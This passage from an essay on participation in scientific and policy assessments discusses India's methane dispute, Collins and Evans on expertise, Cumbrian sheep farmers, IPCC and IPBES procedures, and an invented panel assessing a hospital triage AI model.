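The international assessments also used the Indian measurements. According to Down To Earth's *A lot of gas*, the IPCC's estimate for the world's rice fields had once been 110 million tonnes, and the crop scientist Suresh Sinha was still challenging its figures in 1995. By 1996 the IPCC estimated 60 million, with a range of 20 to 100 million, based mainly on field measurements from several countries, including India. Jairam Ramesh, a later environment minister, recalled in Zee News' *When Indian scientist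 disproved US data on methane emission* that American and international bodies had used the Indian estimate since 1998. He was telling a patriotic story about the physicist A. P. Mitra, but the IPCC's use of Indian data supports his main point.

### Which objections were right?

The critics were right about methane. Jodha's complaint about deforestation was also methodologically sound, because one year of unusually heavy forest clearing can badly distort a ranking.

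The argument about sinks is different, because no measurement can show who owns the ocean's capacity to absorb carbon dioxide. Agarwal and Narain exposed a value judgement that WRI had made without drawing attention to it, but they did not show that their own rule was correct. Someone could reasonably object, for instance, that a country with a fast-growing population would gain from it every year. As in the later dispute over the value of a life, each side's result followed from how it had chosen to add things up.

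The charge of colonialism has the least support. The EPA's extrapolation was careless about Indian conditions, but few people had measured Indian fields in 1990, and using whatever data exist is an ordinary scientific failing. Zhao Songqiao, one of the scholars who commented on the debate, thought the term too strong. Indian scientists also had an interest in the answer, since a low figure helped their government in the climate talks. Their estimate was convincing because they had measured many fields, and anyone could check their results against measurements elsewhere.

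India's reasons for checking the EPA's figure for its methane emissions are little evidence of whether India was right. Dislike of the figure probably helped bring about the 1991 campaign, but the campaign found a real error. If the EPA had put Indian methane at a tenth of the true amount, the Indian government would have had much less reason to check, and the error might have lasted longer. Assessors therefore still have to answer their critics, even when they can show that the critics have a motive.

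The political scientist Frank Biermann, another member of the Harvard project, studied the wider problem in *Big Science, Small Impacts -- in the South?*. He found that the IPCC and similar expert networks had little influence on policy in India. These networks often presented their reports as the consensus of "international science", but few Indians had helped to write the early ones, and the way the reports framed problems tended to reflect northern concerns. Biermann took up the same issue for developing countries generally in *Institutions for scientific advice* (2002).

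His explanation fits the methane case, in which scientists with Indian data would have caught the mistake. But Indian ministries had urgent problems of their own and might have paid little attention to any climate report, whoever wrote it. We can't tell from low influence in a single country how much was due to distrust and how much to other priorities. The methane dispute could still have added to the distrust, because a government that has caught one large error in a foreign estimate has reason to be wary of the next.

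### Telling the reasons apart

The way to separate the four reasons is to change one feature of an assessment while keeping the rest the same.

| Reason for rejection | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Group pride | Whether the named author is an insider or a neutral outsider | Data, method and conclusion |
| Doubt that findings transfer | Where the data come from | Author, method and conclusion |
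| Suspicion of the maker's interests | Whether the outsider stands to gain | Data, method and conclusion |
| Dislike of the conclusion | What the assessment concludes | Author, method and source of data |

Suppose 600 officials in one country's government each read a two-page summary of its methane emissions. The summaries differ only in which of three institutes they name as the author and whether they report low emissions, which the officials would welcome, or high ones. These invented figures show how many officials in each group call the work sound.

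| Named author | Low emissions | High emissions |
|---|---|---|
| The country's own institute | 80% | 60% |
| An institute in a neutral country | 78% | 58% |
| An institute in a rival country | 65% | 45% |

Pride accounts for very little of the rejection here, because acceptance falls by only 2 points when an assessment comes from a neutral foreign institute instead of the home institute. Suspicion of a rival lowers acceptance by another 13 points. Dislike of the conclusion lowers it by 20, even when the officials' own institute reaches that conclusion. A ministry with these results could expect some benefit from replacing the rival institute with a neutral one, but it would still face considerable resistance to bad news.

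Real results might be harder to interpret. Officials might trust the rival as much as the neutral institute when it reports low emissions, and distrust it only when it reports high ones. They could be making an excuse to ignore bad news, but a fair-minded reader would also be more suspicious of the high figure, because a rival in the climate talks has a motive to exaggerate the country's emissions and none to understate them. The home institute's row helps separate these explanations, since it shows how much officials resist the high figure when nobody has a motive to exaggerate it.

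Testing for doubt about transfer would need another version of the summary, in which the same institute reports the same emissions but measured them in another country's fields. India's objection to the methane estimate comes close to a natural test. The objection was largely about where the data came from, and it faded after scientists measured Indian fields and other bodies adopted the result. The test would have been cleaner if Americans had taken the measurements, because then the fields would have changed but not the people measuring them.

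Researchers can also test whether joint authorship removes the objection. If officials accept a rival institute's finding once their own scientists have signed it, they probably objected out of pride or suspicion. To find out which, researchers could compare responses to a neutral institute's finding with and without the home institute as co-author. If officials prefer the joint version, pride is the more likely explanation, since they have no reason to suspect the neutral institute. Joint authorship should do little to persuade officials who simply dislike the answer. It may persuade those who doubt that the findings apply locally, but only if the new authors contribute local data.

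Outside an experiment, assessors can ask likely critics before publication what would persuade them to accept an unwelcome result. For example, a ministry might ask for measurements from its own fields, which the assessors can then provide. If the ministry gets the measurements and then asks for different authors, it probably had another objection all along.

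## Who should count as a legitimate participant?

People usually claim a place in an assessment either because they know something relevant or because they will live with the consequences. Many disputes about membership come from confusing these two claims. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) tried to separate them. They described a problem of legitimacy, in which a closed group of experts settles a public question and the public will not accept the answer. If organisers respond by admitting people without scientific qualifications, they need a reason to stop short of admitting everyone, which Collins and Evans call the problem of extension.

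Collins and Evans thought other sociologists had shown why participation should widen but not how far. They acknowledged that, in practice, secretive experts were still a more pressing problem than overly wide participation. Governments usually have to choose their experts before the scientists agree.

### Expertise without certificates

Collins and Evans would limit participation according to people's experience. Someone has contributory expertise in a field if she can do its work well enough to add to it. Someone with interactional expertise can discuss the work sensibly with the people who do it, but could not do it herself. A sociologist who has spent years among physicists may have interactional expertise in physics.

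Collins and Evans give degrees less weight than experience. In a specialised scientific dispute, the dozen or so people whose opinions count are those who have done the relevant experiments or worked on the theory, and they often have no more certificates than their colleagues. A physicist therefore has no special standing on a question about sheep, but someone who has kept sheep for thirty years may have a good deal. Collins and Evans avoid the phrase "lay expertise" because they regard people with such experience as uncertified experts.

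The same test can justify less public involvement. In July 1984, Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board crashed a train at high speed into a flask used to carry spent nuclear fuel. The flask survived, and the board's chairman said on television that anyone not convinced by this would not be convinced by anything. But other experts noticed that the organisers had taken the wheels off the wagon carrying the flask, and that no rails ran beyond the point of impact. Wheels could have dug into the ground and made the crash worse, and a rail could have pierced the flask. Viewers had no way of knowing that these details mattered. Collins and Evans think experts should have judged the demonstration, including experts chosen by environmental groups.

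### Sheep farmers in Cumbria

Their main example of the opposite mistake comes from the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, after the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986. On 13 May, the Ministry of Agriculture found 1,500 becquerels of radioactive caesium per kilogram in lamb from these hills, above the limit of 1,000. In June it banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and north Wales for three weeks. According to *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, the British restrictions affected more than 4 million sheep on about 9,000 farms.

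Bell and Shaw (2005) explain in *Ecological lessons from the Chernobyl accident* that early measurements suggested the problem would soon fade, because caesium sticks to clay. But the upland soils were peaty, and according to the Food Standards Agency, caesium passed easily from them into the grass and then into the sheep. Five years later, the agriculture minister told Parliament that the government was still restricting 144 Cumbrian farms (Hansard, 1991). The last British controls ended in 2012.

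The farmers knew how hill sheep graze, how rainwater runs off the fells and what a hill farm can afford. In one trial, scientists fenced sheep into plots to test whether spreading a clay mineral on the ground would bind the caesium. The farmers warned that sheep used to the open fell would lose condition in a pen and spoil the results. The scientists ran the trial anyway and later abandoned it.

But the farmers' knowledge would probably not have corrected the scientists' biggest mistake, which was about the chemistry of caesium in peat. A soil scientist who had worked on peat might have caught it. People with practical experience and scientists from other specialties fill different gaps in an assessment.

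The farmers also owned the sheep, which gave them a claim to take part that was separate from their expertise. To distinguish the two claims, Collins and Evans imagine that London financiers had bought the farms as a weekend resort just before the accident and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would have had an owner's right to a say in what happened to the flocks, but they would have known nothing about sheep, and the scientists would still have needed the farmers.

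### AIDS activists and drug trials

The Cumbrian farmers had little influence on the scientists, but American AIDS activists had a great deal. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) reports that by the mid-1990s, activists were full voting members of the National Institutes of Health committees that oversaw AIDS drug development.

The activists knew how patients behaved in trials. Researchers typically gave some patients the drug and others a placebo, and restricted what else they could take. People who expected to die without treatment found these terms hard to accept. Some had their capsules analysed to see whether they contained the drug, some shared pills with other patients, and some secretly took other medicines. A seemingly rigorous trial could therefore give unreliable results. Activists argued that a trial was medical care as well as research, and that a design patients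 could accept would also produce better data.

Epstein identifies four ways the activists won credibility. They learned the language of medical research, established themselves as the patients' political representatives, combined scientific arguments with ethical ones, and took sides in researchers' existing disputes about methods. Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2024), in *Virtual diversity*, think learning the language was crucial. In their view, political pressure may have made scientists listen, but the activists changed the trials because they could propose workable alternatives.

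Few other groups could copy this. Gay communities in American cities already had strong organisations when the epidemic began, and their members included doctors, scientists and teachers. Epstein notes that white, middle-class men dominated these communities and had unusual political influence and fundraising ability for an oppressed group. Drug users who had caught the virus from needles had just as much at stake, but were much less able to organise or to spend months learning virology.

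### Who should do the learning?

Because such cases are rare, Collins and colleagues now argue that scientists should usually do the learning. In this approach, which they call "virtual diversity", scientists spend enough time with people like the Cumbrian farmers to understand what they know, and bring that knowledge into the research. Researchers who did this in the Brazilian fishing village of Siribinha learned from the fishers when local fish spawn, and found that the official closed season fell at the wrong time.

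Collins and colleagues admit that scientists may represent a community badly. After a few friendly conversations, a researcher may believe that she can speak for all of its members. Their critics point to Flint, Michigan, where Marc Edwards, a specialist in lead contamination, found that the city's water was drawing lead out of the pipes. His work led the city to change its supply. But one critic, Parthasarathy, argues that his focus on lead kept him from appreciating other problems, such as Legionnaires' disease. *Virtual diversity revisited* (Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo, 2025) replies that a better translator would have dealt with all the residents' complaints. That may be true, but residents who depend on a translator cannot ensure that they get a good one, and a seat on the panel would at least let them object.

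### Who decides what the question is?

The best-known objections to Collins and Evans are *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (Jasanoff, 2003) and *Seasick on the Third Wave?* (Wynne, 2003). Jasanoff and Wynne both deny that experts should define the question before anyone asks who is qualified to answer it. Wynne, whose research made the Cumbrian farmers famous, restated his view in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter “science”?* (Wynne, 2008). He says his dispute with Collins and Evans is about who decides which concerns matter, and therefore which knowledge is relevant, rather than about how much expertise ordinary people have.

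In Cumbria, the ministry wanted to know how much caesium was in the lamb and how long it would stay there. Many farmers also wanted to know whether some of it had come from Sellafield, the nearby nuclear plant, although the authorities attributed none of it to the plant. A perfect forecast of caesium levels would not have answered that question. One farmer told Wynne that he was torn, because his brother worked at the plant and the local economy depended on it, while farmers he knew from further away believed it was partly to blame. Those farmers told Wynne this too, but were careful about saying it locally. An assessor who invited a single "farmers' representative" might never have heard about this conflict.

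Sheila Jasanoff makes a similar argument about technology policy in *Technologies of Humility*, which recommends that assessors consider how people have framed the problem, who is vulnerable, how gains and losses are distributed, and what people can learn from experience. In the Future Earth interview *‘To be inclusive, you need more voices’*, she cites Agarwal and Narain's complaint that climate assessments treated all carbon alike, whatever activity it came from. Including more Indian chemists would not have addressed that complaint if their only job had been to count the carbon.

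Jasanoff and Wynne are right that the choice of question needs its own justification, since being able to answer a question does not give experts the right to choose it. But their argument does not show who should help to answer it. In the late 1990s, the British doctor Andrew Wakefield publicised a supposed link between autism and the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Some parents had seen symptoms of autism soon after their child's vaccination. Evans's notes from a 2008 workshop record Wynne saying that worried parents were asking "relevant questions". The questions were relevant, and health authorities owed the parents an answer. But a parent who has watched one child fall ill cannot tell whether the vaccine was the cause. Epidemiologists could compare whole countries, and as Collins and colleagues point out, autism had not detectably increased in those that adopted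 the vaccine.

### Six rules for choosing participants

Organisers can choose participants by certified expertise, practical experience, being affected, government appointment, membership of an organised group, or lottery. Most assessments mix these rules, often without explaining why.

People who favour certified expertise argue that it takes training to spot a faulty analysis, and that outsiders can at least check someone's degrees and publications. Requiring certification would have excluded the sheep farmers. It also gives power to whoever awards the credentials, and it doesn't prevent qualified people from misusing them, as Wakefield did. Certified experts can speak for themselves without anyone's permission, but a professor who claims to speak for "science" should be able to name the colleagues who agree.

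Choosing participants for their practical experience brings in people who have long worked with what is being assessed, but leaves out those who will first encounter it later. People can also abuse this criterion by treating experience of a harm as knowledge of its cause. Someone must still decide which kinds of experience count. Collins and Evans would exclude astrologers, however skilled, but admit that they have very little to say about how to draw that line in general.

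Spokespeople are a particular problem under this rule, because a solicitor can defend a landowner's interests but cannot use a farmer's skill with sheep. Collins and Evans suggest that farmers who cannot talk easily to scientists should brief a go-between who can, such as a scientist from an environmental group. *On interactional expertise* criticises the idea behind this for putting activists, journalists and science administrators on the same level of knowledge. A fluent go-between might sound convincing and still misrepresent the farmers, so they should be able to see what he says for them and replace him.

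Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. *Inserting the Public into Science* (2005) adopts the philosopher John Dewey's related idea that people become a public when they recognise that something will have consequences for them. Supporters of the principle see it as a matter of fairness, since an affected community bears the harm if the experts are wrong. Its members may also know things that the experts need. The National Academies cite a federal commission's warning that some groups are more exposed to a chemical because of their jobs or diets, and that assessors often fail to ask them.

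In 2007, the political philosopher Robert Goodin explained the main difficulty with the principle that everyone affected by a decision should take part in making it. Suppose a town must put a waste dump on either the east or the west side of a river. Who is affected depends on which side the town chooses, so nobody can list the participants until the decision they are supposed to make has been made. Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. Since the town could in principle decide almost anything, that comes close to including everyone in the world.

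An assessment panel can shorten the list of affected people by considering only the options that a government is seriously discussing. But whoever draws up the options also determines who counts as affected. For example, an official who wanted to avoid the people on the east bank of a river could leave that side out of the options until later. The principle of including those affected is also hard to apply to future generations, who cannot choose anyone to speak for them. Living people often have no organisation with members and elections to represent them either. A self-appointed spokesperson may be better than none, but organisers should ask when she last consulted the people she speaks for, and invite others who might disagree with her.

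An invitation to take part is also of little use to people who cannot read the documents. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Dilemma of Environmental Democracy* describes a dispute over a toxic waste incinerator in Kettleman City, California, where 70 per cent of the 1,100 residents spoke Spanish. The county wrote a 1,000-page environmental impact report and refused to translate it. The residents sued, and a court ruled that the refusal had prevented meaningful participation. But when citizens at a hearing in Cologne asked for German translations of scientific papers on genetic engineering, critics called the request a diversion. Germany abolished such hearings in 1993.

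Appointment by a government can give a panel member the clearest line of authority. In a democracy, voters choose the government, which appoints the member and can answer for the choice. Governments may also be readier to use a report by people they appointed. This is one reason the UN General Assembly's role in appointing the UN AI Panel matters. But government appointment leaves out people whom no government represents well, such as persecuted minorities. A government can also pick experts who agree with it. In South Africa, President Thabo Mbeki refused to distribute antiretroviral drugs, relying on scientists whom regular journals no longer published. According to Collins and colleagues, many babies were born with HIV as a result.

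Organised stakeholders include companies, trade unions, patients' associations and campaign groups. They can send someone who knows the subject and can speak for thousands of members, who may be able to vote their leaders out. But people who share a problem and have no organisation get no representative, and a company can fund a friendly patients' group. Organisers can reduce this second risk by asking each group how many members it has, how it chose its representative and where its money comes from.

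Random selection is harder to rig because everyone has an equal chance of an invitation and nobody can lobby for a seat. Those who accept do not owe their place to a minister or a company. Denmark is known for a related practice, the consensus conference, in which a panel of citizens questions experts. *Experts on public trial* (Blok, 2007) studies one from 2003 on the use of environmental economics in policy. A random panel is likely to miss small groups and people who cannot take time off work. Whoever writes the briefings and picks the witnesses can steer those who do take part. Although the members may resemble the public, they can speak only for themselves because the public has not authorised them.

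### When should organisers exclude someone?

A ban on everyone with a personal stake would have excluded the Cumbrian farmers, whose income depended on the sheep, and many of the AIDS activists, who needed the drugs. But with no limits, anyone with something to sell could take part in an assessment. Weingart (2019), in *How Robust Is “Socially Robust Knowledge”?*, quotes European Commission guidelines on expert advice that call for "accountability, plurality and integrity". Plurality and integrity conflict here because each exclusion that protects the panel's integrity also makes the panel less varied.

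The conflict is easier to manage if organisers separate giving evidence from judging it. Almost anyone should be free to give evidence, as long as others can check it. The people who write the conclusions need more independence, because readers have to rely on their judgement.

Someone who stands to gain or lose a significant amount of money depending on what the panel finds should not write the conclusions. This would cover the developer's employees and shareholders, and its competitors' employees. Disclosure is enough for a payment that was small or ended long ago. Wakefield's financial interest in his claim about the vaccine became public only later. If he had declared it at the start, editors and journalists would have had a reason to look harder at his evidence. Where everyone with the necessary knowledge has a stake, as in Cumbria, organisers can admit several people whose interests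 differ and say so in the report.

A government official should be excluded if she approved what is being assessed, or if her superiors can tell her what to conclude. A researcher at a public university is also paid by the state, but disclosing this should be enough if the government cannot punish her for an unwelcome finding. The same job can therefore require exclusion in one country and only disclosure in another.

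Organisers should usually require experts to disclose their public advocacy, but not exclude them for it. People who have studied a danger for ten years have often spoken about it publicly, and a panel without them may know very little. Organisers should exclude an advocate from judging the evidence if she is paid to represent one side, or if she has said that no evidence would change her mind. They should apply the same standard to people who have promoted a product as to people who have campaigned against it.

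Collins and colleagues would be stricter, because they think science depends on setting emotional commitments aside. Parthasarathy worries that this would erase the emotion and urgency that affected communities bring. Both concerns seem reasonable at different points in the work. Anger can draw attention to a harm nobody has measured, but it should not affect how anyone counts the cases.

### An invented case: a hospital triage model

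Suppose a city hospital wants to use an AI model to decide who is seen first in its emergency department. The model ranks patients by urgency, based on the nurse's notes and each patient's pulse, temperature and blood pressure. The regional health authority asks a panel of 12 to assess whether the model is safe and fair. One resident in 200 has sickle cell disease, which causes attacks of severe pain that may barely affect pulse or blood pressure. One resident in ten speaks little of the nurses' language, so the notes on them tend to be short.

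| Rule | Who joins the panel | Who may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Certified expertise | Emergency doctors, statisticians, computer scientists | Patients, interpreters |
| Practical experience | Triage nurses, interpreters, people who have had many sickle cell attacks | People who have never needed emergency care |
| Being affected | Patients, staff and possibly anyone living nearby | Future patients, and people too ill to attend |
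| Government appointment | Experts chosen by the health ministry | The ministry's critics |
| Organised stakeholders | The nurses' union, the developer, a sickle cell association | People who speak little of the language and have no association |
| Random selection | Twelve residents | Probably anyone with sickle cell disease |

The last row follows from a short calculation. The chance that a randomly chosen resident does not have the disease is 0.995, so the chance that at least one of the 12 has it is:

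**1 − 0.995^12 ≈ 0.06.**

About 94% of randomly selected panels would have no such member. Organisers could reserve a seat, but then they would be choosing that member because she is affected or experienced, and would need a reason for not reserving seats for other small groups.

The all-affected principle faces Goodin's difficulty, which is that who is affected depends on what is decided. Adopting the model affects patients whom it ranks too low, while rejecting it affects patients who will wait longer because the nurses are overworked. If other hospitals copy the authority's decision, it also affects people who have never been to this city.

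Membership also changes what the panel investigates. A panel of doctors and statisticians might check how well the model predicts death or admission to intensive care. By that measure, a woman who waits six hours in severe pain with a sickle cell attack and then goes home counts as a success. Someone who has been through such an attack would want the panel to count untreated pain as well. A nurse might ask whether she can overrule the model, and what happens to her if she does and is wrong.

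Four candidates have declared an interest:

- A statistician owns a large number of shares in the developer. She can explain how the model works but should not help to write the conclusions.
- A ministry official signed the contract to buy the model. He should give evidence about the contract and take no part in judging the result.
- A nurse has written a newspaper article against the model. She can join if the panel discloses this, and so can a doctor who has praised the model in public.
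- The sickle cell association gets a tenth of its income from the developer. It could still comment on the draft, but the organisers should look for a panel member with the disease who does not depend on the association.

### Different people at different stages

Organisers can use different rules for different parts of an assessment. Collins and Evans divide a technical decision into a political phase and a technical phase. In the political phase, people take part because they have a stake, and can do so through a vote, a survey or a representative. In the technical phase, they take part because of their expertise, so they have to be there in person. The same scientist may take part in both, as a citizen in the political phase and as a specialist in the technical phase.

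The triage assessment could divide the work more finely. Patients, staff and a randomly chosen group of residents would help set the question, including which harms to count. Statisticians, doctors, nurses and experienced patients would gather and analyse the evidence. The residents would then return to discuss how to weigh a missed emergency against a longer queue. This is a judgement about inductive risk, and the statisticians have no special right to make it. Outside reviewers would then check the analysis, and the health authority would decide what to do.

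This arrangement seems better than giving all 12 seats to one kind of participant, but it depends on keeping the stages apart. Wynne doubts that anyone can, because in practice the scientific and political sides of an issue shape each other. Suppose that halfway through, after the residents who asked whether the model was fair have left, the statisticians find 300 records with notes too short to use. Dropping them would be routine data cleaning, but most of them belong to patients who speak little of the language, so the panel would lose much of its evidence about the people the model is most likely to fail.

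In a related criticism, Laurent argues in *Can democracy save children's lives?* that Collins and colleagues separate questions of knowledge from questions of politics. He also argues that they must rework virtual diversity to include legitimacy before it can improve trust in experts.

Whoever runs the handovers between stages also gains power. The panel's staff would turn the residents' discussion into a research question, and could quietly make the question narrower or easier to answer. Several rounds of meetings cost money too, and the people with the least free time would be the first to drop out.

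There is little evidence on whether dividing the work in this way gives better results than a mixed panel that stays together throughout.

The health authority could reduce some of these problems by giving the people who set the question a right to see the draft, and by requiring the statisticians to consult them about any choice that might change the result. The statisticians would have consulted them about the 300 records if they had noticed whose records these were. A nurse or an interpreter working with the statisticians would have been more likely to notice.

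## Does wider participation make an assessment less accurate?

Wider participation makes an assessment more accurate when new participants bring missing data or challenge a mistake that the experts share, and less accurate when they can change a finding for reasons unrelated to the evidence. In the hospital example, the statisticians are about to drop 300 records, and a nurse who notices whose they are improves the analysis. A ministry that could strike out an embarrassing result would make it worse.

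### Credibility and accuracy

Wider participation can lower an assessment's credibility by making the science look political, or raise it by adding local knowledge. Cash and colleagues add that it may reduce salience if the new participants steer the work away from what its original users needed to know.

These effects concern what people believe about an assessment, and a more credible assessment is not always more accurate. Crop scientists, for example, worried that they could not standardise their trials if farmers took part, and that their work would lose credibility. But their conventional programmes had produced crops that did not suit local conditions and lacked qualities farmers wanted, such as tasting good or storing well. A controlled trial can measure yields precisely on a research station and still be a poor guide to what a farmer will harvest. An international maize and wheat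 centre has since tested several ways of sharing the work, some with farmers and scientists cooperating at every stage and others with farmers joining in for only part of it.

### When an outsider's estimate helps

An invented example shows how both effects can arise. Suppose ten scientists each estimate the size of a fish stock, and each is typically wrong by 20 per cent. They all rely on the same offshore catch data, so they tend to be wrong in the same direction, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. If *n* such scientists average their estimates, the typical error of the average, in per cent, is:

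**20 × √(1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) × 0.5).**

For ten scientists this comes to 14.8 per cent. Adding ten more reduces it only to 14.5, and no number of extra scientists would bring it below 14.1, because averaging cannot remove an error they all share.

Now suppose an inshore fisherman makes an estimate from his logbooks. His method is cruder, with a typical error of 25 per cent, but his errors are unrelated to those in the offshore data.

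| Who contributes | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Ten scientists | 14.8% |
| Twenty scientists | 14.5% |
| Ten scientists, plus the fisherman with a quarter of the weight | 12.8% |
| Ten scientists, plus the fisherman with half the weight | 14.5% |
| Ten scientists, plus a fisherman who wants a bigger quota and guesses 40% too high on average, with a quarter of the weight | 16.2% |

The fisherman is less accurate than any of the scientists, but including him improves the combined estimate more than doubling the number of scientists would. If the organisers give him half the weight because that seems fair, most of this gain disappears. If he slants his estimate to get a bigger quota, the combined estimate is worse than the scientists' alone.

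Real assessors do not know these numbers in advance, but they can ask for the logbooks and compare them with landings at the harbour. This comparison is a better basis for deciding how much weight to give the fisherman than his qualifications or his right to be heard.

### How the IPCC divides control

*Analysing the IPCC as Actors, Activities and Forms of Authority* notes that researchers have come to see the IPCC as a leading example of a boundary organisation. The political scientist David Guston defines such a body as one that answers to both sides of the boundary and gives them something to work on together, such as a report or a model (cited in Borie and colleagues' *Knowing like a global expert organization*). Cash and colleagues add that the boundary should be "selectively permeable". In Nebraska, for instance, the farmers' questions reached the scientists, but the scientists kept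 control of their research.

The IPCC tries to achieve this by giving governments and scientists different powers at different stages. Under the procedures in IPCC (2013), a major report goes through seven steps:

1. **Scoping.** Experts nominated by governments, observer organisations and the IPCC's elected officers meet to draft an outline. Governments then decide whether to go ahead and agree on the report's scope.
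2. **Choosing authors.** Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, but the elected officers choose among them and can add others. The authors should reflect the range of scientific views and the world's regions, normally with at least two from developing countries.
3. **First draft.** The authors work mainly from published research. They must identify competing views that have significant scientific or technical support.
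4. **Expert review.** Outside experts normally have eight weeks to comment.
5. **Government and expert review.** Governments and experts comment on a revised draft. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who had no part in writing it and who check that the authors give the comments proper consideration. According to IPCC (2024), they also make sure that the text reflects genuine controversies.
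6. **Approval.** Governments go through the summary for policymakers line by line. They accept the long chapters as a whole, without debating each line.
7. **Publication.** The IPCC publishes the drafts, the review comments and the authors' responses once the report is final.

The authors remain responsible for the chapters, and the summary has to be consistent with them. But after the summary is approved, the authors may have to edit a chapter to match its wording, and they must list these changes in writing.

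The approval meeting usually lasts a week. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* describes what happens to a disputed sentence. The authors sit on a podium and respond to the delegates' requests. If a few delegates remain unhappy, they may talk with the authors in a corridor or at the back of the room. If many remain unhappy, a formal contact group meets separately, with one chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The delegates may then agree on new wording, record the disagreement or delete the sentence.

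Governments cannot easily change a statement without the authors' consent, because doing so would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. But the authors are under pressure to compromise. The philosopher John Broome, an author of the IPCC's fifth assessment, recalled that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. When the authors threatened to resign, the delegates became more cooperative, and the two sides agreed the next day.

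These rules make it much harder for a government to insert a false statement than to remove a true one or make it vague. In 2014, for example, several governments did not want the summary to include a graph of emissions by country income group because of its implications for the climate negotiations. Some authors complained that the document had become a summary by policymakers instead of for them. People who read only the summary cannot tell what is missing from it, though they can check the chapters.

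De Pryck writes, though, that government comments usually make the summary clearer and sometimes provide a "reality check" on the authors' more abstract statements. On the UN AI Panel, by contrast, governments do not approve the text line by line.

### How IPBES differs

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), founded in 2012, follows a similar sequence. Experts review the first draft, governments and experts review the second, and governments approve the summary line by line by consensus. Under its 2015 procedures, no more than 20 per cent of the experts it selects should be nominated by stakeholders, mainly scientific organisations and specialists in indigenous and local knowledge. Governments nominate the rest. If the nominations are too unbalanced, IPBES can ask for more.

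IPBES has gone further than the IPCC in including different ways of understanding its subject. Its first attempt at a common framework relied on "ecosystem services", the benefits that people get from nature. According to Borie and colleagues, Bolivia's delegation objected that this was a Western, market-based view that could turn nature into a commodity, and it proposed a framework built around "Mother Earth". Neither side would give up its terms, so the final diagram includes both sets, in different colours.

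This does not make the assessment less accurate, because the two sides disagreed about how to describe and value nature. The same approach would not work for two conflicting counts of a bird species, since at most one can be right. Assessors can include every perspective on what matters, but they still have to check factual claims.

### Do authors favour their own governments?

Even if authors keep the final say, they may not treat every government's comments alike. Crippa and Bayer tested this in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (2026), using the 4,954 comments governments made on a draft summary of the IPCC's 2022 report on cutting emissions. Their research assistants compared the text before and after revision, and recorded whether the authors had acted on each comment and whether they had deleted anything in response. Crippa and Bayer then left out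 editorial comments and those they could not match to one country and one passage, leaving about 3,640.

For each comment, they calculated what share of the responsible authors worked in the country that had sent it. One American comment, for example, concerned a figure based on two chapters with 24 authors. Three of them worked at American universities, so the share was 12.5 per cent.

The authors incorporated 31 per cent of all comments, and 8 per cent led to a deletion. Countries with many authors tended to do better. The United States, for example, had 37 per cent of its comments incorporated, and 12 per cent led to deletions. But such countries may simply write better comments, so Crippa and Bayer used a model that allowed for general differences between countries and between passages:

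- Each extra percentage point in the share of academics from the commenting country raised the chance of incorporation by about 0.7 points.
- British academics made up 12 per cent of the authors behind a passage on energy demand, which raised a British comment's chance by about 9 points.
- Going from no academics from the commenting country to about a third raised the chance by about 20 points.
- The chance of a deletion rose from 4 to 8 per cent over the same range, but this result is weaker, and one of their alternative models does not clearly show it.

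Crippa and Bayer suggest that academics accommodate their home governments because those governments make prestigious appointments and influence research funding. They do not think governments pressure the authors. They point out that the effect was clearest for academics and uncertain for authors outside research, such as ministry staff. But the estimate for this second group was only slightly smaller, at 0.5 points, and too imprecise to rule out a similar effect, so their explanation is less well supported than the effect itself.

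Comments from countries with many authors on a chapter might also succeed because they are right. A country with outstanding researchers on wind power, for example, will probably have several authors on the energy chapter, and its officials can ask the same researchers to help write their comments on wind. The model accounts for some countries writing better comments in general, but not for countries writing better comments mainly on the subjects where they have many authors. Crippa and Bayer also checked the comments' length, readability and vocabulary, but none of these shows whether a comment is correct.

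Crippa and Bayer's own experiment found no favouritism. They gave 167 IPCC authors six invented draft statements, each with a comment that appeared to come from either the author's own government or another one. The IPCC authors were about 5 points less likely to accept a comment from their own government, a difference too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. Crippa and Bayer note that these authors decided alone, without a full report to point to, and may have been wary of looking biased. In the real process, teams share responsibility for how they respond to comments.

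Even if the favouritism is real, the study measures influence, not accuracy. The Americans asked in their comment why solar power had half the market share of onshore wind when both had about the same capacity. The authors added that wind produces about twice as much electricity for the same capacity, which clearly improved the summary. But an equally good comment from a country with no authors may be more likely to fail, which would let errors affecting such countries survive.

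### The agricultural assessment

The International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development (IAASTD) gave outside groups more power than the IPCC does. John Thompson's *Global Assessments and the Politics of Knowledge* (Future Agricultures, 2008) describes its history. In 2002, biotechnology companies asked the World Bank whether it recommended genetically modified crops for developing countries. Robert Watson, the bank's chief scientist, proposed reviewing the whole range of agricultural technologies and policies instead. The organisers asked over 800 stakeholders what to include, and set up a governing bureau of 30 government and 30 civil society representatives. More than 400 authors worked on the drafts.

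The authors had to explain how agricultural knowledge could reduce hunger and poverty, improve rural life and make development fair and sustainable. They disagreed about what farming was for. Some stressed that farmers also look after the landscape and keep traditions alive, while others saw this as an excuse for protecting rich countries' farmers from competition. Several teams reached deadlock over genetically modified crops and free trade, and their members accused one another of bias.

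One contentious chapter, on helping developing countries generate and adopt research, disappeared. The bureau also cancelled a major modelling exercise shortly before its first results were due in October 2007. Supporters of the exercise said it would have let policymakers compare four possible futures, such as one with freer trade. Civil society groups had objected that the models were not transparent.

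That same month, the large biotechnology companies pulled out. Deborah Keith of Syngenta, one of these companies, complained that the authors had resisted industry's comments. Some academics, mainly agricultural economists and plant biologists, agreed with industry scientists that opponents of modified crops had "hijacked" the assessment. The assessment's supporters replied that it had been through two independent rounds of peer review.

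Governments met in Johannesburg in April 2008 to approve the results. Nearly 60 eventually approved the summary of the main report, but Australia, Canada and the United States did not fully approve it, and an annex records their reservations.

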